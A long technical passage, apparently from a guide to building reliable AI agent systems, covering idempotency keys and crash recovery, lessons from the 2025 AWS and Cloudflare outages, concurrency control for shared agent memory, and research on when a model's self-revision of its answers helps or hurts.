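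Mansoor and colleagues' formula makes a key by hashing the agent's name, the type of action, the content and a rounded time. Their code reuses the key within one call, but a job that restarts after a crash and recomputes the key could get a different one, because the rounded time may have changed. Using the run's scheduled time instead would be safer, because a 2.40 a.m. retry of the 2 a.m. run would still use 2 a.m.

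Hashing the request's details can catch many harmful writes, but it misses some and also matches writes that the task requires. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that such keys would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, depending on which details went into the hash. Across all the confirmed cases, the keys would also have matched required writes in 30 episodes. For example, after a rejected order, an agent emptied the cart and had to add the same product again.

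Building the key from the intended effect is therefore better. For the €40 refund, the key could be "refund, order 7312, line 2, late delivery". The developer decides which facts make two refunds the same, and ordinary code assembles the key from them. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system that works roughly like this. Each tool that changes something has a list of the input fields that form its key, and a repeated call within 24 hours returns the stored result of the first. The paper's experiment measured how often agents completed tasks, not how many duplicates this prevented.

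The key should not include the amount. Some payment services, including the real one that LIMBO imitates, reject a previously used key if the other details have changed. If a second run tries to pay €45 under the key of the €40 refund, the rejection shows that the two runs disagree. If the key included the amount, the second run would have a different key and both payments would go through.

The corrector must save the key before the first attempt, because a crash could otherwise leave a payment under way with no record of its key. Ordinary code should attach the key, rather than the model, because models don't always reuse the same one. In a small trial by Trofimov and Novikov, with one small model and 17 cases, the model kept inventing new identifiers for work it had already done. They also cite *When to Cross the Rubicon* (2026), in which agents made new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries after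 a crash. The agents in LIMBO almost always reused their own keys, probably because they could still see their first attempt in the conversation, which a scheduled job that restarts after a crash usually can't.

Keys also expire. RetryBench assumes the service stores them for 24 hours, which is also the default in Pan and Hou's system. If a nightly job fails at 2 a.m. and its next run starts 24 hours later, the service may have deleted the key and would then pay again. A job that resumes after such a gap has to check the provider's ledger first. By then, any request that was in progress when the job failed has probably finished.

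When a service doesn't accept keys, the builder can look for an operation that is idempotent without one. In LIMBO, for example, refunding a whole charge a second time produces an error and moves no money. If no such operation exists, the safest course is to record the outcome as unknown and not retry until there is evidence of what happened. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, includes this rule. Under it, some of the help desk's refunds will arrive late. That delay is acceptable for refunds, but the shop might prefer to risk sending a routine apology twice.

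### When the second run decides differently

Keys prevent duplicates only if the second attempt requests the same operation as the first. A traditional program usually repeats its request, but a language model may produce a different one. Suppose the corrector pays the €40 and crashes before it emails the customer. On the second run, the model processes the same ticket but selects a €25 voucher instead. The voucher has its own key, so the service issues it, and the customer wrongly gets both even though each operation took effect exactly once.

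Setting the model to its least random mode does not solve this. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output. They surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call took effect exactly once. A step that includes a call to a model therefore can't be idempotent as a whole. The remedy is to let the model decide once, save the decision, and have ordinary code apply it:

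1. The scheduler gives the run a name based on its scheduled time, such as "corrections, Monday, 11.15", and saves the list of faults that the run will handle.
2. For each fault, the model decides what to do. The code saves the decision with all its details, including the amount, the text of the email and the keys. If a decision for that fault already exists, the code keeps the old one and discards the new one.
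3. The code carries out the saved decision and records each answer from the payment and email services.
4. When all the steps for a fault have succeeded, the code marks the fault as processed.
5. After a crash, the run starts again under the same name, skips the processed faults, and completes the saved decisions without asking the model again.

A crash at any point is then harmless. If the run crashes before the code saves a decision, nothing outside has changed, so the model can decide again. If it crashes after the payment but before the code records the response, the code resends the request with the same key and receives the original result. If two copies of the run start at once, both use the first decision to reach the database, as long as the database rejects a second one.

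The code should mark a fault as processed only after paying the refund. If it marked the fault first, a crash before the payment would leave the customer without the refund. For the same reason, the code should mark a payment as done only once the money has moved. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends that outside services confirm when an effect is permanent and visible, not just that they have accepted the request.

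Databases have long used this method, called write-ahead logging, in which they log each change before making it. Products such as Temporal and Restate apply it to longer jobs by saving every unpredictable result and reusing it after a crash. *LogAct* (2026) notes that these products expect a developer to lay out the steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The corrector suits these products fairly well because it has only a few kinds of action.

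For an agent with more freedom, *Tracking State Footprints* proposes logging every model output and every tool response. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that does this, storing each model response under a hash of the complete request. When the agent repeats a request during a replay, the system returns the stored response instead of calling the model.

A self-update can make logged responses unusable, because the hash covers the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. Suppose a correction run crashes at 1.50 a.m., the learner edits the instructions at 2 a.m., and the run resumes at 2.10. Its requests no longer match those in the log, so the run can't reuse the stored responses. Changing the workflow can have the same effect. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that these systems require the program to repeat its recorded steps in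 the same order, and that an incompatible edit makes the replay fail unless the developer has marked the versions. The learner should therefore wait until all runs have finished, or each run should save the configuration version it started with and resume under it.

The learner also needs to be safe to repeat. If it runs twice on Tuesday's tickets, the second run also reads the notes from the first and may count the same customer ratings again, making the refund note stronger without new evidence. To prevent this, the learner should always start from a saved copy of Monday's memory, save its result as "memory, Tuesday", and mark the day's tickets as used. A second run then finds the finished version and stops. Anthropic's dreaming feature makes this easier because it writes a new store and leaves the old one unchanged.

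Some jobs don't need a new decision each time. *Good to Go* (2026) presents a system that records the tool calls an agent makes when it first does a routine task, then repeats them on schedule without the model. In the developers' own test, 100 repeats in a row used the same sequence of calls. The method would suit an hourly job that always collects the same figures, but not the corrector, which has to judge new tickets every hour.

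### Operations that are wrong or out of date

An idempotent operation can still be a mistake. If 0.8 is the wrong threshold, repeating the job sets the same wrong value, and a false note saved under a fixed name is still false. A third of the harmful recoveries in Trofimov and Novikov's sample involved a deletion or a wrong first-time write, such as an order for a product nobody had requested. A key based on the request's details would not have prevented all the harm in any of the six recoveries with a wrong first-time write. Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what an agent may change during recovery, and comparing the final state with the task instead of searching only for repeated calls.

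Saving decisions also makes it easier to apply an outdated one. If the corrector crashes at 11.16 and restarts at 5 p.m., the refund it saved may no longer be due, because a reply agent could have settled the complaint with a replacement in the meantime. The key stops the shop from paying the refund twice, but not from paying it once when it is no longer due. Before applying a saved decision, the code should recheck that the reason for it still holds, and discard the decision if it doesn't.

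## Keeping concurrent jobs from undoing one another

Even if a job rechecks a saved decision just before applying it, another job can change the record between the check and the write. The first job then applies a stale plan, which is a decision based on a state that has since changed. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a stale plan set off a disruption of Amazon's cloud that lasted more than 14 hours. The software was conventional automation without AI agents.

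### The AWS outage of October 2025

Many of Amazon's services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it through the DNS, the internet's address directory, which points them to load balancers (machines that spread requests over many servers). Software must update the directory whenever load balancers fail or new ones start. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a planner regularly issues a new plan listing load balancers and each one's share of traffic. Three enactors in separate data-centre zones apply the plans to a list of endpoints, the addresses customers connect to. The enactors work independently so that updates continue if one fails.

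The outage developed in six steps:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began working through the endpoints. It met unusually long delays and had to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile the planner issued many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second enactor then started a clean-up job that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
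4. At the same time, the first enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
5. The clean-up job deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the endpoint's address record became empty.
6. The loss of the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no enactor could apply another plan.

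New connections to DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region began to fail at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the fault to the address records by 12.38 a.m. By 1.15, temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery. Engineers restored the records by hand at 2.25, and customers could connect again by 2.40.

### Repairs that prolonged it

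After the database came back, another automated system hindered its own recovery. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server, a claim that lapses unless EC2 renews it every few minutes. Renewal needed DynamoDB, so leases lapsed during the outage, and EC2 couldn't start new machines on servers without one. At 2.25 the lease manager tried to re-establish all the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out and it queued them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says no recovery procedure existed for it. At 4.14 engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the lease manager's hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5.28 every server had a lease.

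A busy system can stop making progress if it keeps working on expired jobs. Suppose a payment failure leaves the help desk's corrector with 200 cases, and it handles 30 an hour. The scheduler requeues any case not finished within two hours but leaves the old entry in place. The corrector finishes 60 cases in time, then spends more than four hours on the 140 expired entries, while their replacements expire too. From then on, every entry it reaches has already expired, even if no new cases arrive. If the code skipped expired entries, or admitted only 60 cases at a time, the backlog would clear in under seven hours.

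Another backlog delayed network settings for new virtual machines. The system that checks load balancers put these machines into service before their settings arrived, so checks failed even where the equipment was healthy. As results alternated between failing and passing, the software kept removing capacity from the directory and putting it back. This extra work slowed the checking system, triggering an automatic switch away from whole zones that removed even more healthy capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6.52 a.m. Engineers turned off the automatic switch at 9.36, which brought the healthy capacity back, and turned it on again at 2.09 p.m.

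Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service, automatically replaced machines whose credentials had expired. But no replacements could start, so the affected clusters stayed unavailable in a "modifying" state, and operators did not restore the last of them until 4.05 a.m. on 21 October. A repair job should have the replacement running before it takes the old machine out of use.

AWS disabled the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a switch between zones, throttle incoming work based on queue length, and add tests of lease recovery. The capacity limit is worth copying wherever an agent can take things out of service, because if an analyser suddenly reports that half the notes in a memory are faulty, the analyser is more likely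 to be faulty than the notes.

### Five rules and the steps they would have stopped

The company's summary doesn't explain how it will fix the fault, but the sequence of events suggests five rules.

| Rule | Step it would have stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check the version at the moment of writing | The old plan replacing the newer one | Rejected writers must redo their work |
| Reject writers with an old number | The same overwrite, however late it arrives | The storage must remember the highest number for each record |
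| Give each record one writer | Two enactors updating the same endpoint | Updates stop if that writer fails |
| Never delete what is in use | The clean-up job deleting the active plan | Every use must be on record, and old versions take up space |
| Keep a repair path that doesn't depend on the broken state | The enactors' failure to replace the empty record | Someone must build and test a second path |

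For the version check, a writer sends the version number it last read, and the storage accepts the write only if the record still has that number. The storage must do the comparison and the write as a single operation. Kleppmann (2016) explains in *How to do distributed locking* that a check by the writer isn't enough, because a program can pause at any point, including just after its check, and a network can deliver a request late. He cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

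The delayed enactor was retrying its updates, and a retry that fetched the current version number but kept the old plan would have passed the version check. A fencing token, which is a number that rises each time a writer gets permission to write, prevents this. In Kleppmann's example, a program with token 33 pauses for so long that its lease lapses. Another program gets token 34 and writes. When the first program resumes, the storage rejects its write because 33 is lower than 34. etcd, a data store that programs use for such locks, includes a demonstration of this technique. In the AWS case, the plan's generation number could have served as the token. The storage would need to remember the highest number for each endpoint, since an enactor updates them one by one.

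A single writer would also have prevented the overwrite, but Amazon ran three enactors so that updates would continue if one failed. A lease can restrict writing to one enactor at a time and allow another to take over after a failure. The system still needs a fencing token, because a writer may pause past the end of its lease and then resume writing.

The clean-up job chose which plans to delete by age alone. It should also have checked, in the same operation as the deletion, whether any endpoint still used the plan. The endpoint would then have kept an outdated list of load balancers, most of them probably still working, until an enactor replaced it. Software often does this check by counting the uses of an item. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that such counts prevent early deletion but don't show whether the item is out of date.

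A repair program should be able to write a complete, known-good record without reading the broken one or relying on tools that need the failed service. If the storage uses numbers to detect stale writes, the restored record needs a new, higher number even though its content is old, or the storage would reject it.

### A file that was good and bad by turns

Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on 18 November 2025 that began with a generated file. Its network carries traffic for many websites and scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a file listing the features, or traits of a request, that it uses to calculate the score. Software regenerates this file from a database every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

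At 11.05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions as part of a gradual update. On the updated parts of the database, the query that builds the file returned duplicate rows. The file normally lists about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the traffic software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. The query ran every five minutes, on either an updated or a not yet updated part of the database, so a good file could follow a bad one. The network kept failing and recovering until the update had reached the whole database and every file was bad.

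The alternation misled the engineers, because internal errors don't usually go away by themselves. They first suspected an attack, and the company's status page, which runs on outside equipment, happened to go down at the same time. Customers saw the first errors at 11.28, but the team didn't concentrate on restoring an earlier file until 13.37. At 14.24 it stopped generating and distributing new files, and by 14.30 a good file had ended most of the failures. All services were back at 17.06.

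A loop that keeps producing new versions also makes it hard to test a fix, since any recovery may be due to the next version. It therefore makes sense to stop the updates before diagnosing a self-updating system that behaves erratically. A log showing the version in use beside the error rate would have made the pattern much easier to recognise.

Cloudflare now plans to check its own generated files as strictly as files from users. For the help desk, ordinary code would check each new memory for size, duplicates and format before any agent loads it, and keep the previous version in use if a check fails. Falling back to a default value can be worse than an error. An older version of Cloudflare's traffic software kept running with the bad file but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots by score also blocked real visitors. In a related failure, AWS's support site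 locked out legitimate users. The site could bypass an account-data system that failed to respond, but during the outage that system returned invalid responses.

### The learner and the corrector at night

So far only the learner can write to the help desk's shared memory. Suppose a developer lets the corrector edit it too, so that it can remove a harmful note within the hour. At 2 a.m. the learner reads version 41 and starts a rewrite that takes 40 minutes. At 2.15 the corrector deletes a note with a wrong delivery time, which creates version 42. At 2.40 the learner saves its rewrite of version 41, which restores the deleted note, and no job reports an error. Database engineers call this a lost update.

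With a version check, the storage rejects the learner's save because the memory is now at version 42. The learner has to start again, and if the corrector makes an edit at quarter past every hour, the second attempt (2.40 to 3.20) also fails. The third succeeds at 4 a.m. A learner that needed more than an hour would never succeed. Giving each note its own version number reduces these conflicts, but checking notes individually would miss the case where the learner has merged the deleted note into another one.

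Giving each record one writer is simpler. Only the learner writes to the memory, and the corrector writes to a separate list of suspended notes. The code that loads the memory for an agent leaves out every note on that list, so a suspension takes effect immediately. The learner reads the list the next night and permanently removes those notes from the memory. This works only if each note keeps the same name, because a suspended note that was renamed could be loaded again.

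Clean-up needs particular care when a language model does it. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model reviews related entries whenever a new one arrives, and keeps, rewrites or deletes each of them. The model also deleted facts about other subjects that the new entry didn't affect. For 13 percent of the facts, searching the memory afterwards returned no version at all. The learner should therefore mark notes as replaced and let ordinary code delete them later, once no unfinished run refers to them. *MoM* (2026) warns that this familiar database method is harder with agents, because a fallible model has to recognise from the wording that two notes concern the same thing. The system must also keep replaced notes out of what agents normally read. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that contradictory rules in a memory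 make an agent switch back and forth between them.

### Measurements with agents

Language models lengthen the time between a job's reads and its writes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a model may think for seconds or minutes, while a tool call takes milliseconds. In a test they cite, multiple coding agents scored 63.3 percent with separate copies of the files and 55.5 percent with shared ones, slightly worse than the 57.2 percent a single agent scored.

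In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one shared record where each save replaced the last, and work silently disappeared in all 20 trials. In a larger test, 590 of 639 saves came from agents whose view of the shared data didn't match the actual data. With version checks on everything the agents had fetched, none of 638 did. But when several agents wrote one text together, a language model judge found contradictions in all the texts that kept every contribution, compared with 86 percent of those where later saves overwrote earlier ones. Version checks prevent lost work, but someone still has to decide which of the contradictory statements is right.

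Strict checks can also use up the time saved by running agents simultaneously. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ten pairs of conflicting tasks and ran each pair ten times under each method. Without coordination, only 13 percent of runs ended in a correct state. Locks, which make one agent wait while another uses a record, greatly improved the results but were only 4 percent faster than running the agents one after the other. Agents often blocked each other completely, and one had to start again. Letting both agents work and restarting one after a conflict was 7 percent slower than taking turns and used 83 percent more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

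Their own method notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent repairs only the affected part of its work. It was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns but used 15 percent more tokens. In 5 of the 100 runs, the agent wrongly judged that a change didn't matter. Taking turns used the fewest tokens and was the most reliable method. *VST* (2026), a design for agents that search for investment signals, avoids conflicts by having a single controller apply updates one at a time. The help desk could do the same by pausing the corrector while the learner runs. Some customers would wait up to an hour longer at night, but that delay is worth accepting because there would be no conflicts to resolve.

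One of Lyu and colleagues' cases shows that allowing only one writer per record isn't always enough to prevent conflicts. One agent repaired programs that ran a faulty version, while another set up a trial copy of one of them. They never wrote to the same record. But the copying agent had read the version number before the repair, and the repairing agent had listed the programs before the copy existed. Both reported success, and the copy was left with the faulty version, ready to receive customers at the next release.

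Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, define a check for this kind of error. For each input x of a plan, F(x) is the version that the plan used, C(x) is the version that the acting agent holds, and H(x) is the current version according to the input's owner. The action may go ahead only if

F(x) = C(x) = H(x) for every input x

The corrector might have decided on the saved refund from version 3 of the ticket, before a replacement made the refund unnecessary and created version 4. When the corrector resumes, it may well load version 4, so C and H agree. But the refund is still based on version 3, and only F shows that. In 30 test runs with a change inserted after planning, agents that checked only whether their data was current acted on the stale plan every time. With the full check, all 30 runs ended correctly. The method depends on ordinary code that records each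 plan's inputs, and it can't detect a change in an input that nobody listed.

Locking each tool call separately doesn't prevent conflicts, because the lock is released between calls, while the model generates its next step. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents that cancelled and changed the same orders. The agents broke the rules for valid orders 4.9 times per run with these locks and 5.0 times without locks. Locks held for a whole job, from reading to writing, prevented every violation but made agents wait for one another.

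Actions that nobody can undo need to wait until every check has passed. Mohammadi and colleagues found that when software sent emails immediately and tried to compensate afterwards, 400 of 500 emails belonging to failed jobs went out. None did when the software held emails until the job was final, but 300 still went out when a developer's label wrongly marked the email tool as reversible. *Cordon* (2026) also holds back outside effects until it has checked the whole task.

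*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to shared memory, using a support agent's refund as its example. The software blocks the refund until the claim that the order qualifies has passed its checks. It also rejects a late write based on an old copy of the memory, however trustworthy the writer. If the claim later proves false, the software withdraws it and the notes derived from it, but can only record that the refund was paid. MemTX did well in the team's tests, but these were written around the failures it is designed to prevent.

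A small gap remains after the last check, because the ticket is in the shop's database and the money is with the payment provider. The corrector can close this gap by first marking the ticket "refund in progress", with a version check on that write. Reply agents must then leave the ticket alone until the payment has an outcome. If the corrector crashes, the mark stays, and the resumed run completes the payment under its original idempotency key.

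## Deciding when an agent should revise its own work

Version checks ensure that a correction applies to the current ticket, but not that it is better than what it replaces. Suppose a reply agent correctly tells a customer that the return period has ended. The corrector prompts the model to double-check, and the model reverses its answer and accepts the return without any new information. If the corrector had first looked up the delivery date and found that the parcel came a week late, the second answer would have been based on evidence that the first one lacked.

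Researchers call revision without new evidence intrinsic self-correction. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) recounts an early warning about it from Huang and colleagues in 2023. GPT-4's score on 200 school maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers, but rose to 195 when it revised only the answers known to be wrong.

The main obstacle seems to be finding the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) showed that models could improve their answers once they knew where the error was. In *RefineBench* (2025), a test with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, most models gained little from five rounds of unaided revision but a lot from guided feedback. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided reflection even when they were told only whether their first answer was right.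 Some of that gain may come from guessing, because on a question with four options, a model that drops the rejected answer and picks at random will be right a third of the time.

A model's own doubt is a weak basis for deciding whether to revise its work. Some models write "Wait" mid-reasoning and then backtrack. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) planted errors in unfinished reasoning to test how well this word tracks them. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "Wait" after 73.7 percent of the faulty passages, but also after 25.4 percent of the sound ones. At those rates, if one passage in ten were faulty, about three in four uses of "Wait" would follow sound passages.

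### The break-even point

Whether revision helps depends on two rates. The harm rate h is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate r is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Suppose 540 of the help desk's 600 daily replies are right and 60 are wrong, with h at 5 percent and r at 35 percent. Revising every reply corrects 21 and makes 27 wrong, leaving six more wrong replies than before, even though the model is seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

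If a is the share of right answers before a revision, the share afterwards is

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than ah, so a must be below r/(r + h). In the example, that limit is 87.5 percent and the help desk starts at 90 percent, so revision lowers its accuracy. If r and h stay the same, further rounds bring accuracy closer to the limit from either side, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r − h. This is the delay-free correction loop with a gain of r + h, except that accuracy settles at r/(r + h) instead of 100 percent.

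The more accurate an agent already is, the harder it is to improve its answers by having it revise them. Reitich points out that the recovery rate must be at least three times the harm rate when 75 percent of the answers are right, and at least 19 times when 95 percent are. At 95 percent, no recovery rate can make up for a harm rate above 5.3 percent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds of revision. They calculated an accuracy curve from the rates in a single round and report that the measured accuracy followed it closely. Llama3-8B ended at the same accuracy whether they set its starting accuracy at 0%, 100% or several values in between. But they don't report how far the measurements fell from the curve, ran only some of the 64 possible combinations of model and benchmark,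 and show that the rates stay constant only for Llama3-8B. The models also saw only the latest answer in each round, so a corrector that keeps the whole conversation might behave differently.

### Two worked cases

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts spoiled and repaired answers for 29 models with publicly available weights. One model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark. It got 2,921 right, then spoiled 159 of these on revision and repaired 122 of the 349 wrong ones. The spoiling rate h is therefore 5.4 percent, the repair rate r is 35.0 percent, and the limit is about 86.5 percent. The model started above this limit, at 89.3 percent, and one round of revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

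The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the same recovery rate on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but a much higher harm rate of 19.1 percent. One round of revision still raised its accuracy from 17.4 to 43.0 percent, because it started with few right answers that revision could make wrong. Repeated rounds could raise its accuracy to at most about 65 percent.

However, the low starting score is suspicious. In Reitich's tests, a related model, Llama 3.2, solved 72 percent of the problems from this benchmark on its first attempt. Zhang's setup may have given the model little room to work out its first answers, and part of the gain may come from giving it a second chance to work them out.

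These limits also assume that the rates stay the same in later rounds, which data from one round can't establish. The recovery rate is likely to fall, because the first revision repairs the easy mistakes and leaves the hard ones. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance in each round of repairing any given answer in half of its wrong answers, and can never repair the other half. Its recovery rate is 35 percent in the first round but only about 16 percent in the second. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* let models revise up to five times, sometimes with help from another model, and found that the rounds after the first added almost no information. A builder can use the formula to reject revision when accuracy already exceeds the limit, but accuracy that starts below the limit may never reach it.

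### How often unaided revision helps

Zhang's study covers 82 combinations of model and task, including a third benchmark, Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can judge if correlations support a causal claim. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 27.6 points for one model on Corr2Cause to a loss of 61 points for another on BoolQ.

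The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Yang and colleagues likewise found that asking "Are you sure?" lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on maths problems.

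Zhang tested no leading commercial models, but *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included some. The rates and limits in the following table are calculated from that paper's counts. SAT problems require finding values that make a logical formula true, BBEH consists of hard reasoning puzzles, and HLE consists of expert-level exam questions.

| Model and task | Right before | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Right after one round | Limit |
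|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% | 37% |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant. A SAT solution is hard to find but easy to check by inserting the values and seeing whether the formula holds. Across the BBEH puzzles, revision also tended to help more where answers were easier to check, although language models rated how easy they were to check. At the help desk, it could be more useful for a model to recheck a refund total than to recheck whether an apology sounds sincere.

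*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which resist self-correction. Stav and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. Gemini 3 Pro repaired a larger share of its errors than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice puzzles (25 against 20 percent) but a smaller share on the open ones (9 against 14 percent). Stronger models have since appeared, and a builder who uses one can't assume that it will repair its errors at the same rate as either model.

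### Revising after an outside check

A program can do some checks without relying on a model to judge the work. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program checks mathematical claims while the model is still writing. If the two sides of an equation don't match, the program stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty step and adds a note with the value of each side. The note doesn't give the right answer, and the program steps in at most three times per question.

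A model can fail to correct its work even when it is told exactly what is wrong. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing texts that met strict rules, such as an exact word count or certain required words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 percent, but other recent models did much worse, including GLM-5.2 (75.7 percent) and Qwen3.7 Plus (69.0 percent). The weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded in 17.4 percent of cases.

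Better first drafts don't explain these gaps. When Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B finished 43 to 77 points ahead of three models of similar or larger size. Some models barely responded to the feedback. One usually left the length unchanged when the program's feedback was to cut up to ten words or add up to twenty, so its gain was zero.

Models that fail also tend to repeat themselves. Between 79 and 90 percent of failed attempts, depending on the type of rule, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. On the word-count tasks, when all the drafts so far were repeats, the odds of success in the last four rounds were about a twentieth of the odds when none were. Deleting the earlier conversation made two models more likely to write something new, by 42 and 49 points, but raised their final success by only 11 and 5 points. A corrector should therefore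 treat a repeated draft as a sign to stop.

These checks were always right, but real ones often aren't. *ExeCRE* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes tests for its own code. In one case, the first solution passed all the official tests but failed a test based on a faulty reference program, which wrongly indicated that it needed repair. One existing method for using such tests was less accurate than the unrevised code in every round. ExeCRE discards tests from reference programs whose estimated reliability is below 0.95, which greatly reduced false alarms.

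### Revising only some answers

A gate is a rule that decides which answers to revise. It works by lowering the starting accuracy of the group being revised. Suppose the analyser flags 80 of the 600 replies, and 45 of these are wrong. At the same rates as before, revision repairs about 16 and spoils about two. Revision helps even though almost half the flags were mistaken, because the 80 replies start at 44 percent accuracy, far below the limit of 87.5 percent. This assumes that flagged replies have the same harm and recovery rates as the rest, which a builder has to check.

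Zhang tested gates that learn from past examples when a model should revise its answer. The gates use information available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer has the right format. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0 percent. Llama-3.1-70B lost 1.1 points when it revised every answer and gained 1.4 with a gate.

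Other gates barely helped or did harm. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1 to 83.7 percent on Corr2Cause when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1 with its gate. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gated answers scored 26 points higher than the first answers, but revising everything achieved all but 0.6 points of that gain. Zhang also recorded a choice for each model and task between never revising, always revising and using the gate. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answers.

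Zhang acknowledges that complete answer-by-answer records confirm the revision results for only two of the 82 cases, both on GSM8K. For many of the gates, nobody can now confirm that the test questions were separate from the questions used to build the gates, so the reported gains may be too high. In one of the two confirmed cases, the model had 533 right answers both before and after revision, because the software kept the old answer whenever the model didn't clearly ask for a change. In the other, many answers came from reasoning that hit a length limit. The results are good evidence that gates can both help and hurt, but the individual percentages are less certain.

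### Separate graders and shared blind spots

Many of the help desk's replies have no exact test, so a builder may want a second model to judge them. Anthropic sells this as a feature called "outcomes". The developer writes a rubric that describes a good result, and a grader with its own context window (the text that a model can process at one time) compares the work with it. If the work falls short, the grader lists what needs to change and the agent tries again. In its own tests, Anthropic reports success rates up to 10 points higher than with ordinary repeated prompting, with the largest gains on the most difficult tasks. The announcement doesn't include the number of good results that the extra passes spoiled.

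Running the grader in a separate context doesn't remove mistakes that it and the agent would each make on their own. Suppose a shop counts the return period from delivery, but the model tends to count it from purchase. Of the 60 wrong replies in a day, 40 come from this misreading. A grader built on the same model passes all 40. It catches 15 of the other 20, and the agent fixes 12 of those. The grader also rejects 25 replies in which the agent happened to apply the rule correctly, and the agent changes 20 of them to the wrong date. Nearly every reply now passes the grader, so its scores look very good even though the shop has 68 wrong replies instead of 60. The wrong corrections can also spread to other agents that read them.

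Using another model as the grader may reduce the overlap, but Reitich's experiments show that a second model can also make results worse. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8 percent of 500 arithmetic problems by itself, but only 67.4 percent after reading solutions by a weaker model, Mistral. Reading Llama's solutions raised Mistral's score from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. In a programming test, Llama revised 357 programs that already worked and broke 28 of them. When it also saw material that Mistral had written for the same tasks, it broke 100. Reitich tested helpers, which offer a solution, rather than graders, which only judge one, but a grader that explains what to change is close to a helper.

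Graders have other biases. In one of Reitich's tests, a model choosing the best of four answers picked the first one in 79 percent of cases. After he shuffled the order, it still picked whichever came first in 67.5 percent. *Inherited, Not Invented* compared two model judges with human experts on how often a model revised its reasoning during training. The experts found that revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent of sentences, while one judge's results showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 percent.

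The best protection is to give the grader facts that the agent didn't have, such as the delivery date from the carrier or the payments in the provider's ledger. In the example above, ordinary code could calculate the end of the return period, so neither model would need to interpret the rule.

### A procedure for the corrector

The builder can test a planned revision step on old tickets before it touches any customer's case:

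1. For each category of ticket, collect a sample and have people decide the right outcome. The system must not be able to change these tickets or learn from them. The grader can't supply the outcomes, because its blind spots would then disappear from the results.
2. Run the revision step on every ticket in the sample with the same model, instructions and tools as in production. Record whether each answer was right before and after.
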